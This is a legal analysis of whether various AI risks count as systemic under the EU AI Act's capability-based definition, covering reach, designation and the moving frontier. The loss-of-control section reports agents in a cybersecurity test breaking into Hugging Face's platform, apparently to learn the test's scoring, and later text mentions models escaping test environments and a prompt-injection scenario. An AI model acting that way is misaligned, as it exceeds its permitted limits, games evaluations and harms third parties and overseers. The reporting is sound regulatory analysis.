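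On the level reading, cyber offence is specific to high-impact capabilities for almost any baseline clearly below the frontier. On the category reading, the result depends on how the risk is described. Cyberattacks in general are not new, since GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 34 challenges, but breaking into a hardened network without help apparently is new. The presence reading includes cyber offence under either description.

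### Biological weapons

Hacker and colleagues use weapons of mass destruction to illustrate the level reading, but the evidence is much weaker for biological weapons than for hacking. The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found no significant effect from access to AI models. It randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had these models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous questions and answers) switched off.

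The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that a person with access to models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a person without it. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that access reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

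Models help much more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's because the researchers did not assign everyone at random and ten participants alternated between working with and without models.

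METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published a commentary on this gap by one of the laboratory trial's authors. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory. A capability score can therefore rise steeply while the risk, at least from novices, hardly changes.

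Neither experiment tests whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, as Article 3(65) requires, because both use a person without AI as the baseline. If the frontier models of 2025 multiplied a novice's accuracy by four and an older chatbot would have multiplied it by 3.8, hardly any of the improvement would be specific to those capabilities.

A few trials do compare one model with another. One study listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) found an improvement of 2.53 times with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. If both figures use the same control group, people did about 1.5 times as well with the stronger model as with the weaker one. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind were extremely small, some with only 8 to 10 participants, so the true ratio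 could be quite different.

Anthropic ran another such trial for the system card (a published safety assessment) of Claude Mythos Preview. The trial measured the number of critical failures in virology protocols that participants wrote. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, the average was 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5. The most capable model did best, but Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so failures did not fall steadily with each new model. No participant produced a complete protocol. If one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, a protocol with four is as useless as one with six, and the better model has not yet increased the risk.

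The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 novices made a plan for a biological weapon using either Beam, developed by Reflection, or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither gives novices material help. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to release Beam when Kimi K3 is already available. It is less useful under Article 3(65), because if both models have high-impact capabilities, neither can serve as the baseline for the other.

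Most of these trials also test novices, who may not be the people to worry about. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judges that the model falls short of its threshold for creating novel weapons, but says this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic is assessing its own product, though it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this risk.

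On the level reading, biological weapons probably qualify, because stronger models seem to give more help and some of the people they help already have laboratory skills. But a provider would struggle if it had to use published trials to prove a significant increase. Signatories to the Code of Practice avoid this difficulty because the Code requires them to treat the risk as systemic.

### Loss of control

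The evidence on losing control of an AI model is mostly expert judgement, because nobody can run a randomised trial of it. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

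That judgement fits the level reading closely. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the risk should be lower still in weaker models and grow as models improve. However, METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so it is uncertain whether the risk is low in the first place.

It also shows that a risk can be specific to high-impact capabilities and still be small. Whether a low probability of catastrophe is enough for "a significant impact on the Union market" depends on how much weight severity gets.

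Incidents suggest that an unwanted tendency becomes more dangerous when a model is more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's platform. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. A much weaker model might have been just as willing to ignore the test's limits, but it could not have broken in. The provider of a frontier model therefore cannot dismiss a risk merely because earlier models had the same tendency.

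Loss of control is the only risk in this group that might pass the category reading under a broad description, because there is very little to lose control of in a chatbot that only answers questions. But developers had trouble directing and correcting models long before 2026, so a lawyer who defined the category as "the model does something its operator did not want" could still exclude the risk.

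### Manipulation

Manipulation is also on the Code's mandatory list, but a model's ability to persuade seems to depend less on its size than on how people train and instruct it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The researchers used 19 models and measured how far participants' opinions moved. They separated several influences:

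- **Scale:** each tenfold increase in training compute went with about 1.6 percentage points more opinion change.
- **Post-training:** additional training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive.
- **Prompting:** the instructions given to a model made it up to 27% more persuasive.

Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 percentage points, slightly more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

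This evidence is awkward for the level reading. Post-training can change a model's capabilities, and Article 3(64) is about capabilities, not compute. A small model trained to persuade could therefore match the most advanced models at persuasion. If it can, the risk is not much greater at the frontier, and persuasion is a poor example of something only the best models do well. Prompting weakens the link further, because a user can change the instructions without changing the model.

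The experiments do not settle the matter, because they measured conversations with consenting volunteers. A manipulation campaign also requires someone to choose the targets, run the accounts and adjust the message over several weeks. A frontier model that could do all this unattended might greatly increase the risk, even if it were no more persuasive in a single conversation. The Code's description of the risk is broad enough to cover this, but nobody has yet measured that increase as directly as the AI Security Institute measured hacking.

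### Discrimination

Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, although they call the evidence on model size and bias mixed. Larger models can show less explicit bias, such as openly prejudiced statements, after training with feedback from people or other models. But a 2024 study of more than 50 models suggests that implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations and choices, increases with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models. Another 2024 study found that larger models are not necessarily fairer.

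These studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they cannot show whether the frontier models of 2026 discriminate more than the models just below them. Even for the older models, mixed findings are not enough for the level reading, which requires a *significant* increase.

Hacker and colleagues close this gap mainly by arguing that the most advanced models have a wider reach, because companies use them in more areas, so the same bias does more damage. They also mention that users trust these models more, which is closer to an argument about capability, because people may trust a model more when it performs better.

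Trust in a more capable model can increase a risk even when the model is less biased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model unfairly rejects 6 out of 100 applicants from a minority, and a recruiter who checks every decision corrects 5 of those mistakes. A frontier model unfairly rejects only 3, but it works so well that the recruiter stops checking. The number of applicants who are unfairly rejected in the end rises from 1 to 3. This increase comes from what the model can do, not from how many companies use it, so it could satisfy the level reading. However, a regulator would need evidence that recruiters do check less when a model works better.

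Hacker and colleagues argue that bias affects the market because biased hiring keeps workers out of jobs that suit them and biased credit scoring makes it harder for some groups to borrow. That seems plausible, but the argument applies to biased models of any quality, so it does not help show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

Their verdict is defensible only if reach or trust makes up for the weak evidence on bias. The same evidence also raises a problem for the Code, which requires providers to treat manipulation as a systemic risk but lets them decide whether discrimination is one. If the test is how steeply a risk increases with capability, the research does not clearly support treating the two so differently.

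### False statements

Hallucinations are the hardest case for the level reading, because better models generally hallucinate less. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study of two models that are now long out of date, in which the hallucination rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4.

More recent results show that the decline has not been steady. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a test with questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older and generally less capable o1. Later that year it reported that GPT-5, when it reasons before answering, had a hallucination rate 65% lower than o3's on a different test. One generation can therefore be worse than the last, but these figures give no evidence that false statements become more common as models approach the frontier.

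Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to counting hallucinations as a systemic risk. Although the best models make fewer errors, they may present them more convincingly, in better prose and with sources that look correct but are misleading. Readers might then be more likely to act on the errors.

The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show roughly how strong this effect would have to be. The error rate fell from 40% to 29%. If each error does the same damage, readers would need to act on each one about 1.4 times as often for the total harm to stay the same, and about 2.8 times as often for it to double. People may well trust a polished answer that much more, but Hacker and colleagues cite no study that measures this.

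Their verdicts on discrimination and hallucinations are also hard to reconcile. They argue that wider use of the most advanced models makes bias specific to those models, but they don't apply this argument to false statements, as they should, since these reach just as many people. Without the argument, both risks are in much the same position on the level reading, except that the evidence on bias is mixed and the evidence on false statements mostly counts against the link.

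They also point to the Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk, which includes hallucinations. But as with bias, being on that list does not show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Only the presence reading easily includes false statements.

### Sexual images made without consent

Weaker models are already good enough to cause harm through fake sexual images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable image models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals, mostly women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. These models were variants of freely available image generators, not the leading companies' products.

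A more advanced model might make such images slightly more realistic or easier to produce, but an image that already convinces the victim's colleagues does not become much more harmful by looking more realistic. The risk is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities on either the category or the level reading.

The case of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, may seem to contradict this. Grok, which is available inside the social network X, produced sexual images of people there without their consent on a large scale. By January 2026 the BBC was reporting that it also appeared to have made sexual images of children. Because xAI develops frontier models, a reader could take this as a frontier risk.

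But the harm did not depend on a frontier ability, since older tools could also alter a photograph in this way. The difference was that people could make the images and publish them to a large audience in the same place. Hacker and colleagues call it a nearly perfect example of a risk that arises from building a model into a platform, and describe the result as the industrialisation of sexual harassment. The harm was severe, but that does not make it specific to high-impact capabilities. The case shows how much the definition can leave out, because xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter and could still argue, on the level reading, that its duty to assess systemic risks does not cover these images.

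On the presence reading, xAI would have no such argument, because the harm comes directly from the ability to generate images.

### Energy use

Unlike the harms discussed so far, the environmental damage from electricity and water use comes from running the model, not from what it does or produces. One therefore has to ask whether the damage is a risk of the model's *capabilities* before comparing how large it is for different models.

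Hacker and colleagues think that environmental harm qualifies. They argue that computing needs and water consumption typically grow with model size, so the most advanced models do disproportionate damage. They single out reasoning models, which perform many more calculations before giving an answer. They also think the damage affects the Union market through the economic effects of climate change. Their argument is a straightforward use of the level reading, since weaker models cause the same type of harm to a lesser degree.

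Energy use, however, can change while capabilities stay the same. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one needs ten times as much electricity because its developer designed it badly. The extra damage is not specific to the models' capabilities, which are identical. A large, wasteful model far below the frontier could also use more electricity than a compact one at the frontier. Energy use depends on computation, which is only a rough proxy for capability.

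A defender of their verdict could answer that some capabilities require a lot of computation. A reasoning model solves difficult problems partly because it works on them for longer, so its electricity use is a consequence of exercising an advanced capability. This argument covers only the electricity that no known design could save, and a provider would have to separate that from the rest before it could say how much of the harm was specific to the capability.

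The Act suggests that legislators saw energy use as separate from high-impact capabilities. Annex XI lists a model's known or estimated energy consumption among the technical details that providers of general-purpose models generally have to document, whether or not the model is classed as having systemic risk. This does not rule out a further duty for the most advanced models. But if legislators had regarded energy use as a consequence of high-impact capabilities, they would probably have addressed it in the rules for those models.

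The condition that the risk can spread through the value chain is also an obstacle. A biased or unsafe model passes its defects on to the products that businesses build with it. Those products also use electricity, but the resulting environmental damage does not spread from one product to the next in the same way. Hacker and colleagues also rely on the Code's mention of the environment, but that mention only obliges providers to consider the risk.

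Their verdict on environmental harm is therefore less convincing than their verdict on discrimination, even though the evidence that larger models use more energy is much stronger than the evidence that they are more biased. Frontier models may well do more environmental harm, but the definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and this harm comes mainly from computation. For the same reason, even the presence reading probably excludes it.

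### The risks compared

The table applies the three readings to all eight risks, based on current evidence and without considering how many people use a model. For the category reading, it uses broad descriptions such as "cyberattack". "Yes" means only that a risk meets the specificity requirement.

| Risk | Category reading | Level reading | Presence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No | Yes | Yes |
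| Biological weapons | No | Probably, but trials are small and mixed | Yes |
| Loss of control | Possibly | Probably, based on expert judgement | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Uncertain, as training and prompting matter more than scale | Yes |
| Discrimination | No | Unproven | Yes |
| False statements | No | Unlikely, unless people act on better models' errors much more often | Yes |
| Sexual images made without consent | No | No | Yes |
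| Energy use | No | Probably not, as the harm comes from computation | Probably not |

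## Whether wide use can make a risk systemic

A widely used model can do more harm than a more capable one because it reaches more people. The AI Act takes account of reach in two places, in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the definition of systemic risk, reach is a reason why a risk matters to the Union market. In the rules on designation, it is a reason to put a model in the more heavily regulated tier, perhaps even a model with ordinary capabilities.

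### Reach in the definition of systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a model's reach can be what gives a risk its significant impact on the Union market, but the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. If half the employers in Europe used the same biased model to sort job applications, its provider could hardly deny the impact on the market. The provider could still argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because an older model would be just as biased.

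The drafting history supports this reading, because the November 2023 text made reach an alternative to capability and the final definition does not. Logic also supports it, because if wide use were enough to make a risk specific, every risk that affected the market through reach would be specific, and the specificity requirement would add nothing to the market condition for those risks. Even the Spanish version, in which the capabilities or models must affect the market, requires the risk to be specific to those capabilities.

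### Reach as a route into the tier

The provisions on classification support the opposite view. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces the official text of Recital 111, which explains how to classify models. One sentence of the recital starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" and concludes that a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The part about reach does not follow from the premise, because if systemic risks come from high capabilities, a large number of users is no evidence of them.

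The wording about reach may be left over from the November 2023 draft, but a recital cannot add a ground for classification that is not in the articles.

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in" point (a). This wording is awkward because point (a) sets out capabilities but no impact. Recital 111 refers to capabilities or an impact equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold", meaning the compute threshold. That suggests comparing the model's impact with that of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

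In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission explains the compute threshold in terms of impact, saying that this much compute suggests a model could significantly affect the market through its reach or potential negative effects. The two routes into the tier would then have impact in common. But compute is a poor predictor of reach, since the size of a training run does not determine how many customers a model will attract.

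Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it designates a model. Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*, a compliance company's copy of the text, notes that the wording has not changed since adoption. Five criteria concern the model itself: its parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, and test results. The other two, its impact on the internal market and its number of registered end users, concern its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model, but it gives no figure for end users.

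The presumption about business users has a weaker legal effect than the compute presumption. It counts businesses that have access to a model, even if few use it, and it settles only one of the seven criteria. Gaining a 10,000th business customer does not automatically impose new duties on a model's provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the provider of a model below the compute threshold need not meet the safety and security duties unless the Commission designates the model. For a model designated because of its impact, those duties start when the provider learns of the decision.

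Reach matters much more under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), where the number of users determines which platforms and search engines have systemic-risk duties. Hacker and colleagues point out that the DSA does not limit those duties to risks from the "most advanced" platforms.

### Counting a model's users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring a model's reach by counting the people who interact with it directly. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot but excludes those who only read an article that somebody else generated with it. Counting those readers would put almost every internet user within the reach of the major models.

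Companies that give people access to a model would report each month how many users had sent it more than a set number of requests. Where users don't have to register, the companies would count IP addresses instead. They would also count customers who connect their own software to the model. One such customer may run an app with a million users, so app operators would have to report their user numbers too. The Commission would add up the figures for each model.

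Röttger and colleagues think reach should probably matter only when a model has millions of users. They leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand reports of user numbers. They reject easier measures, such as downloads and news coverage, because these show a model's popularity but not how many people use it.

Röttger and colleagues' definition leaves out many of the people a biased model would harm, because they treat receiving an automated decision as indirect exposure. Suppose 200 recruitment agencies each have 50 employees who use the same model, and together they assess 5 million job applicants. The definition would count the 10,000 employees but none of the applicants.

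Annex XIII has a similar gap. If a provider sells access to 300 software companies, and 50,000 employers use their products, it is unclear whether the model has 300 business users or 50,000. The presumption would not apply at the lower figure, although the Commission could still find that the model's reach had a high impact.

### What the provider of a designated model must assess

Suppose a company released a model called Clerk in 2023. It is cheap and reliable but much less capable than the most advanced models, and 15,000 European businesses now use it for customer service, recruitment and lending. The Commission designates Clerk as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk because of its impact. Article 55 then requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but Article 3(65) defines those risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, which Clerk does not have.

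Hacker and colleagues argue that a model belongs in the tier only if it presents systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, and that this requires high-impact capabilities. On this view, the Commission could not have designated Clerk. But a model with high-impact capabilities already meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), so if designation required them too, the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) would have almost no use. Assuming that the Commission can designate Clerk, there are three possible answers.

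The most literal answer is that the duty is nearly empty. Clerk has no high-impact capabilities, so none of its risks can be specific to them. In paragraph 34 of its guidelines, the European Commission likewise infers that a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risks.

Designation would still have some effect. Clerk's provider would have to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if no systemic risk were found. The provider would also have to test the model by attacking it, but these tests are meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and if this answer is right, Clerk has none. If Clerk were open source, its provider would lose the exemption from some documentation duties.

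It would be strange, though, for the Commission to designate a model because of its impact and then not require the provider to examine that impact. The guidelines also suggest that the Commission does not apply paragraph 34 to designated models. According to paragraph 42, it may accept a provider's argument that a model presents no systemic risks and still designate that model later. The Commission could therefore decide in January that a model presents no systemic risks because it lacks high-impact capabilities, then designate it as a model with systemic risk in June because it had gained customers.

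**Designation makes the impact equivalent for all purposes.** On this view, Clerk's impact substitutes for high-impact capabilities throughout the rules, including in the definition of systemic risk. The Commission once seemed to read the Act this way. Its Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, which predates the final Code of Practice, describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". It cites Article 3(65), which does not contain those words. It adds that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach.

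Paragraph 5 of the later guidelines mentions only the most advanced models. The Commission may have changed its position or just written a shorter summary.

The best textual support is in Article 52(5), which lets the provider of a designated model ask for a reassessment. According to the European Commission's page on that article, the Commission decides whether the model still presents systemic risks "on the basis of the criteria set out in Annex XIII". Two of those criteria are about reach, so for designated models the Act connects systemic risk with the number of users. The word "still" also implies that the model presented such risks when the Commission designated it. A lawyer for Clerk's provider could reply that the criteria are only evidence, and that "systemic risks" has the same meaning in Article 52 as in Article 3.

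If impact replaces capability, a risk would presumably have to be specific to Clerk's wide use. Röttger and colleagues define risks from reach as risks that exist only when many people use a particular model. That definition would suit this interpretation, though they don't propose it. The baseline would be the same model with few users. Suppose Clerk's answers on a political question change the mind of one user in a thousand. Clerk would then change 20 minds if it had 20,000 users, and 20,000 if it had 20 million. But a terrorist looking for help with a weapon needs only one account, so that risk depends much less on how many other users Clerk has.

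The Code of Practice would give Clerk's provider almost the opposite priorities, because it requires the provider to assess the risk of biological weapons but leaves bias to the provider's judgement. Röttger and colleagues, who studied the March 2025 draft, found that most of the Code's procedures would work for risks that come from a model's reach. A provider could, for example, report tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. The duties could therefore be useful for Clerk, but this finding doesn't show that Article 3(65) requires its provider to apply them to bias.

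**"Specific" has a loose meaning.** Under the presence reading, many of Clerk's risks would count as specific to high-impact capabilities, because they come from abilities that the most advanced models also have, such as writing fluent text and sorting applications. But this would change the meaning of "specific to" for every provider in the tier, and frontier developers would have to treat false statements and ordinary bias as systemic risks. That is a large change to make for the sake of models that the Commission designates because of their impact.

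The second answer is the most convincing for designated models. It gives designation a practical effect, fits Article 52(5), and leaves the specificity requirement in place for all other models. However, it adds an exception to a definition that contains none, and a court might hesitate to uphold a fine on that basis. The Commission could reduce this problem by using the designation decision to name the risks it was worried about.

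### The argument that better models have more users

Hacker and colleagues make a different argument about reach. They argue that discrimination is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities because frontier models are more widely used and trusted, even though the evidence on model size and bias is mixed.

The argument assumes that more capable models are used more widely. This may often be false, because a business that needs to sort thousands of applications has good reason to choose the cheapest model that does the job adequately. The figures in this table are invented.

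| Model | Unfair rejections per 1,000 decisions | Decisions a year | Unfair rejections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 3 | 2 million | 6,000 |
| Cheap small model | 3 | 20 million | 60,000 |
| Older model | 5 | 8 million | 40,000 |

If the comparison includes the number of decisions, the frontier model poses the smallest risk of the three. Discrimination would then be less specific to advanced capabilities than if reach were left out. Anyone who relies on reach when frontier models are the most popular has to accept this result when they are not.

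Hacker and colleagues provide an objection to their own premise when they criticise the compute threshold elsewhere in the paper. They argue that it may miss smaller systems that are deeply integrated into critical infrastructure, while catching compute-intensive models that society hardly uses. If that is right, how widely a model is used can differ from how capable it is. The legislators seem to have thought so too, since Annex XIII lists reach separately from test results.

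The most capable model may have the most users for reasons other than its capabilities. A company can gain customers by cutting its price or by making its model the default in software that people already have. Harm from this extra use is specific to the company's commercial position, and a weaker model in the same position would cause it too.

A narrower version of the argument works better. Suppose only a frontier model can run a whole recruitment process without supervision, from reading applications to conducting interviews. Employers would then hand over the process because of an advanced capability, so the bias in the model's decisions would depend on that capability even if the model were no more biased than an older one. Trust based on a model's performance also depends on its capabilities, but trust in a famous brand does not.

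This version would not cover all discrimination by frontier models. A provider would have to separate the uses that advanced capabilities made possible from those in which its model merely replaced an older one. A frontier model that sorts the same applications as Clerk, with the same bias and the same amount of checking, adds no risk specific to those capabilities.

### One old model in many products

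Clerk is a hard case because its danger comes from the number of products that rely on it. Hacker and colleagues call this kind of risk a "monoculture effect", in which a single model underlies hundreds of applications and its faults appear in all of them at once. A biased model could distort hiring, lending and online content moderation at the same time.

Shared failure can be worse than the same number of separate failures. Suppose a million qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of them. There are 500,000 wrong rejections in total, whatever software the employers use. But the number of people whom all five employers reject can vary enormously:

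- If the five employers use different models whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five wrongly reject the same person is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. That happens to about 10 people.
- If all five use Clerk, and Clerk judges the same application in the same way each time, it happens to 100,000 people.

Real cases would fall in between, because employers give a model different instructions and different models often share some biases. But the example shows that counting errors, or even multiplying them by the number of users, can miss much of the harm. If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can try another, but that does not help if both employers use the same model.

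Security flaws can spread in the same way. If a hidden instruction in an email could make Clerk reveal customer data, criminals could try it against every business that lets Clerk read its email.

These risks closely fit most of the definition of systemic risk. They can affect a large part of the Union market, and they spread from the model to the products businesses build with it. But they don't require frontier capabilities, so they fail the specificity requirement on the category and level readings. Without designation, Clerk's provider would not have to assess them as systemic risks, even if Clerk had been one of the most advanced models when it came out.

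Röttger and colleagues think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so they expect its risks to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities. But they consider it almost certain that reach is already causing harm, whereas people disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are. Their study covers how biased answers gradually influence large numbers of users. It leaves out models that are dangerous because of where people use them, such as in hospitals or the financial system, so it does not cover every way Clerk could cause harm.

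### Designations so far

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its reach. Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Some secondary accounts report that it published a list of three models in May 2026, but the Commission's website does not confirm this. Even if such a list exists, it would not show that any of the three was included for its reach, because the list must also cover models classified as having systemic risk because of their capabilities.

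Early enforcement has concerned other matters. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a European Commission news item of 25 November, mentions requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped their test environments, but does not mention any designation.

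The scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert. At its November meeting, the panel discussed "socio-technical risks" as well as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The socio-technical risks could lead the panel to consider widely used models with ordinary capabilities, but Röttger and colleagues give reasons why the Commission might hesitate to designate them. The Commission would have to supervise more providers and hire experts on the social effects of AI, and some people would say it was neglecting the dangers of frontier models.

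## What follows from a moving frontier

Clerk, the hypothetical model that 15,000 European businesses use, may have been one of the most advanced models when it came out in 2023. Rivals have since overtaken it, although Clerk has not changed. Whether a model can lose its high-impact capabilities in this way depends on the reference set, the group of "most advanced" models in Article 3(64). On the moving reading, this set changes as better models appear. On the fixed reading, the standard is either the models of a particular date or a stable level of capability, so a rival's release makes no difference.

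### The Commission's moving reading

The European Commission adopts the moving reading in paragraph 38 of its guidelines. It expects the level that makes a model one of the most advanced to "change over time, as capabilities increase and risks evolve", and does not regard it as "a fixed level of capabilities". Its first reason, the comparative wording of Article 3(64), is a good one. Its second is that high-impact capabilities decide which models are in the heavier tier. This is a poor reason, because a test that decides who has expensive duties could just as well be fixed.

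Under paragraph 39, when a provider argues that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". That can be long before release, since a provider may have to notify before training is complete. Suppose a provider notifies in January and forecasts a score of 60% on a test where the best existing models score 50%. By the time the model comes out in September, the best rivals score 85%. The model is then well behind the frontier, but it still falls in the systemic-risk tier because the Commission compares it with the models that existed in January.

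Neither paragraph covers a model that was at the frontier when it joined the tier but later fell behind, so the moving reading has two versions. If models are compared continuously, a model leaves the tier once enough rivals have overtaken it. If they are compared only at entry, the bar rises for new models but older ones stay in.

The Commission has not said whether models are compared with the frontier continuously or only at entry. Article 51 classifies a model by whether it *has* high-impact capabilities, and the present tense suggests a continuous comparison. The phrase "at the time of notification" suggests a comparison at entry. So does paragraph 24 of the guidelines, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's "entire lifecycle", though a provider could reply that this duty ends when the model leaves the tier. The Commission describes ways to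 contest a classification but does not mention models dropping out automatically when better ones appear.

A continuous comparison would also fit poorly with the Commission's broad concept of a model. In paragraph 23, the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large initial training run as part of the same model's life. A model could therefore fall behind and leave the tier in spring, then improve through further training and rejoin in autumn, without becoming a new model.

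### The case for a fixed reading

In their September 2025 draft, Hacker and colleagues defend the fixed reading, which they call "static". They suggest anchoring it either to the models that led the field when the Act entered into force in August 2024 or to a capability threshold that rises only slightly over time. Hacker and Holweg make the same case in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a law journal article published online in December 2025. Hacker co-wrote both, so the article is not independent support.

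Hacker and colleagues mainly argue that a model does not become less dangerous when a rival releases a better one. If OpenAI's GPT-4o left the systemic-risk tier because newer models outperformed it, it would still have the same users and the same place in critical systems. They contrast this with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform can leave the heavier tier when its user numbers fall, a change that usually does reduce risk. A model can fall behind its rivals even while its user numbers are rising.

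They add that the danger may even grow, because developers move their safety work to the newest models and leave flaws in older ones unpatched. They give no figures, but this is plausible. If it is true, a continuous comparison would end the provider's duties just when the model most needed attention. A duty that never ends also has a drawback, since it gives the provider a reason to withdraw an old model altogether. Withdrawal would end the danger from a model that runs only on the provider's servers, but not from one that people have already downloaded.

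Hacker and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that providers cannot plan if a competitor's release can change their obligations. A competitor's release can only remove duties from an existing model, and a provider that has built a compliance programme can keep it. Businesses that build on the model have a better complaint, because they may have relied on the provider's duties when they chose it.

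The last major argument about the compute presumption is that if the frontier moves while the threshold stays at 10^25 operations, more and more models will pass the threshold without being among the most advanced. Their providers could immediately rebut the presumption, and classification would then depend entirely on the vague test of which models are "most advanced". Hacker and Holweg consider the fixed threshold "effectively impossible to reconcile" with a moving reference set.

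The systemic-risk paper that Hacker and colleagues published in 2026 still describes a "moving target problem", but its main text omits the draft's comparison of static and dynamic interpretations. The published version is much shorter, so the omission does not necessarily mean that they changed their minds.

### Which way the compute threshold should move

The conflict with the compute presumption is smaller than Hacker and Holweg suggest. The presumption still affects a model that turns out to be middling, because the heavier duties apply until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments.

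*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also points to a recital in which the legislators explain that the compute threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. According to the European Commission, it has the power to make such changes so that the thresholds stay in line with "the state of the art". That fits the reading in which the frontier moves, because the level of August 2024 would soon stop being the state of the art.

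Article 51(3) mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. Better algorithms point towards a lower threshold, while more efficient hardware points towards a higher one because the leading developers can afford larger training runs. Suppose, with invented rates, that the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, while the leaders use four times as much computation each year. After two years, the threshold would have to fall from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^24 to keep covering models at the original level of capability. To cover only the leaders, it would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^26, which is 64 times the lower figure.

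The two readings can therefore require opposite changes to the threshold. The higher threshold that France and Germany wanted in 2025 makes sense on the moving reading, but on the fixed reading it would exclude models that should be in the tier. As long as the Commission leaves the figure at 10^25, the presumption will stay fixed while the definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier.

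### Wording and proportionality

The wording of Article 3(64) favours the moving reading. A superlative without a date, such as "the tallest building in Europe", normally refers to the time when somebody applies it. The legislators also used dates when they wanted them, for instance in the transition period for models on the market before August 2025, but Article 3(64) contains none.

A fixed bar would also cover more and more models over time. GPT-4o was one of the leading models in August 2024. If every model that matches it belongs in the tier, ordinary products from small companies will eventually have duties that the legislators meant for the frontier. The tier will also include more than the handful of providers that the chairs of the Code of Practice expected. Hacker and colleagues allow for slight increases in the bar when the technology changes fundamentally, but with frequent increases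 the bar would follow the frontier, as it does under the moving reading, only more slowly.

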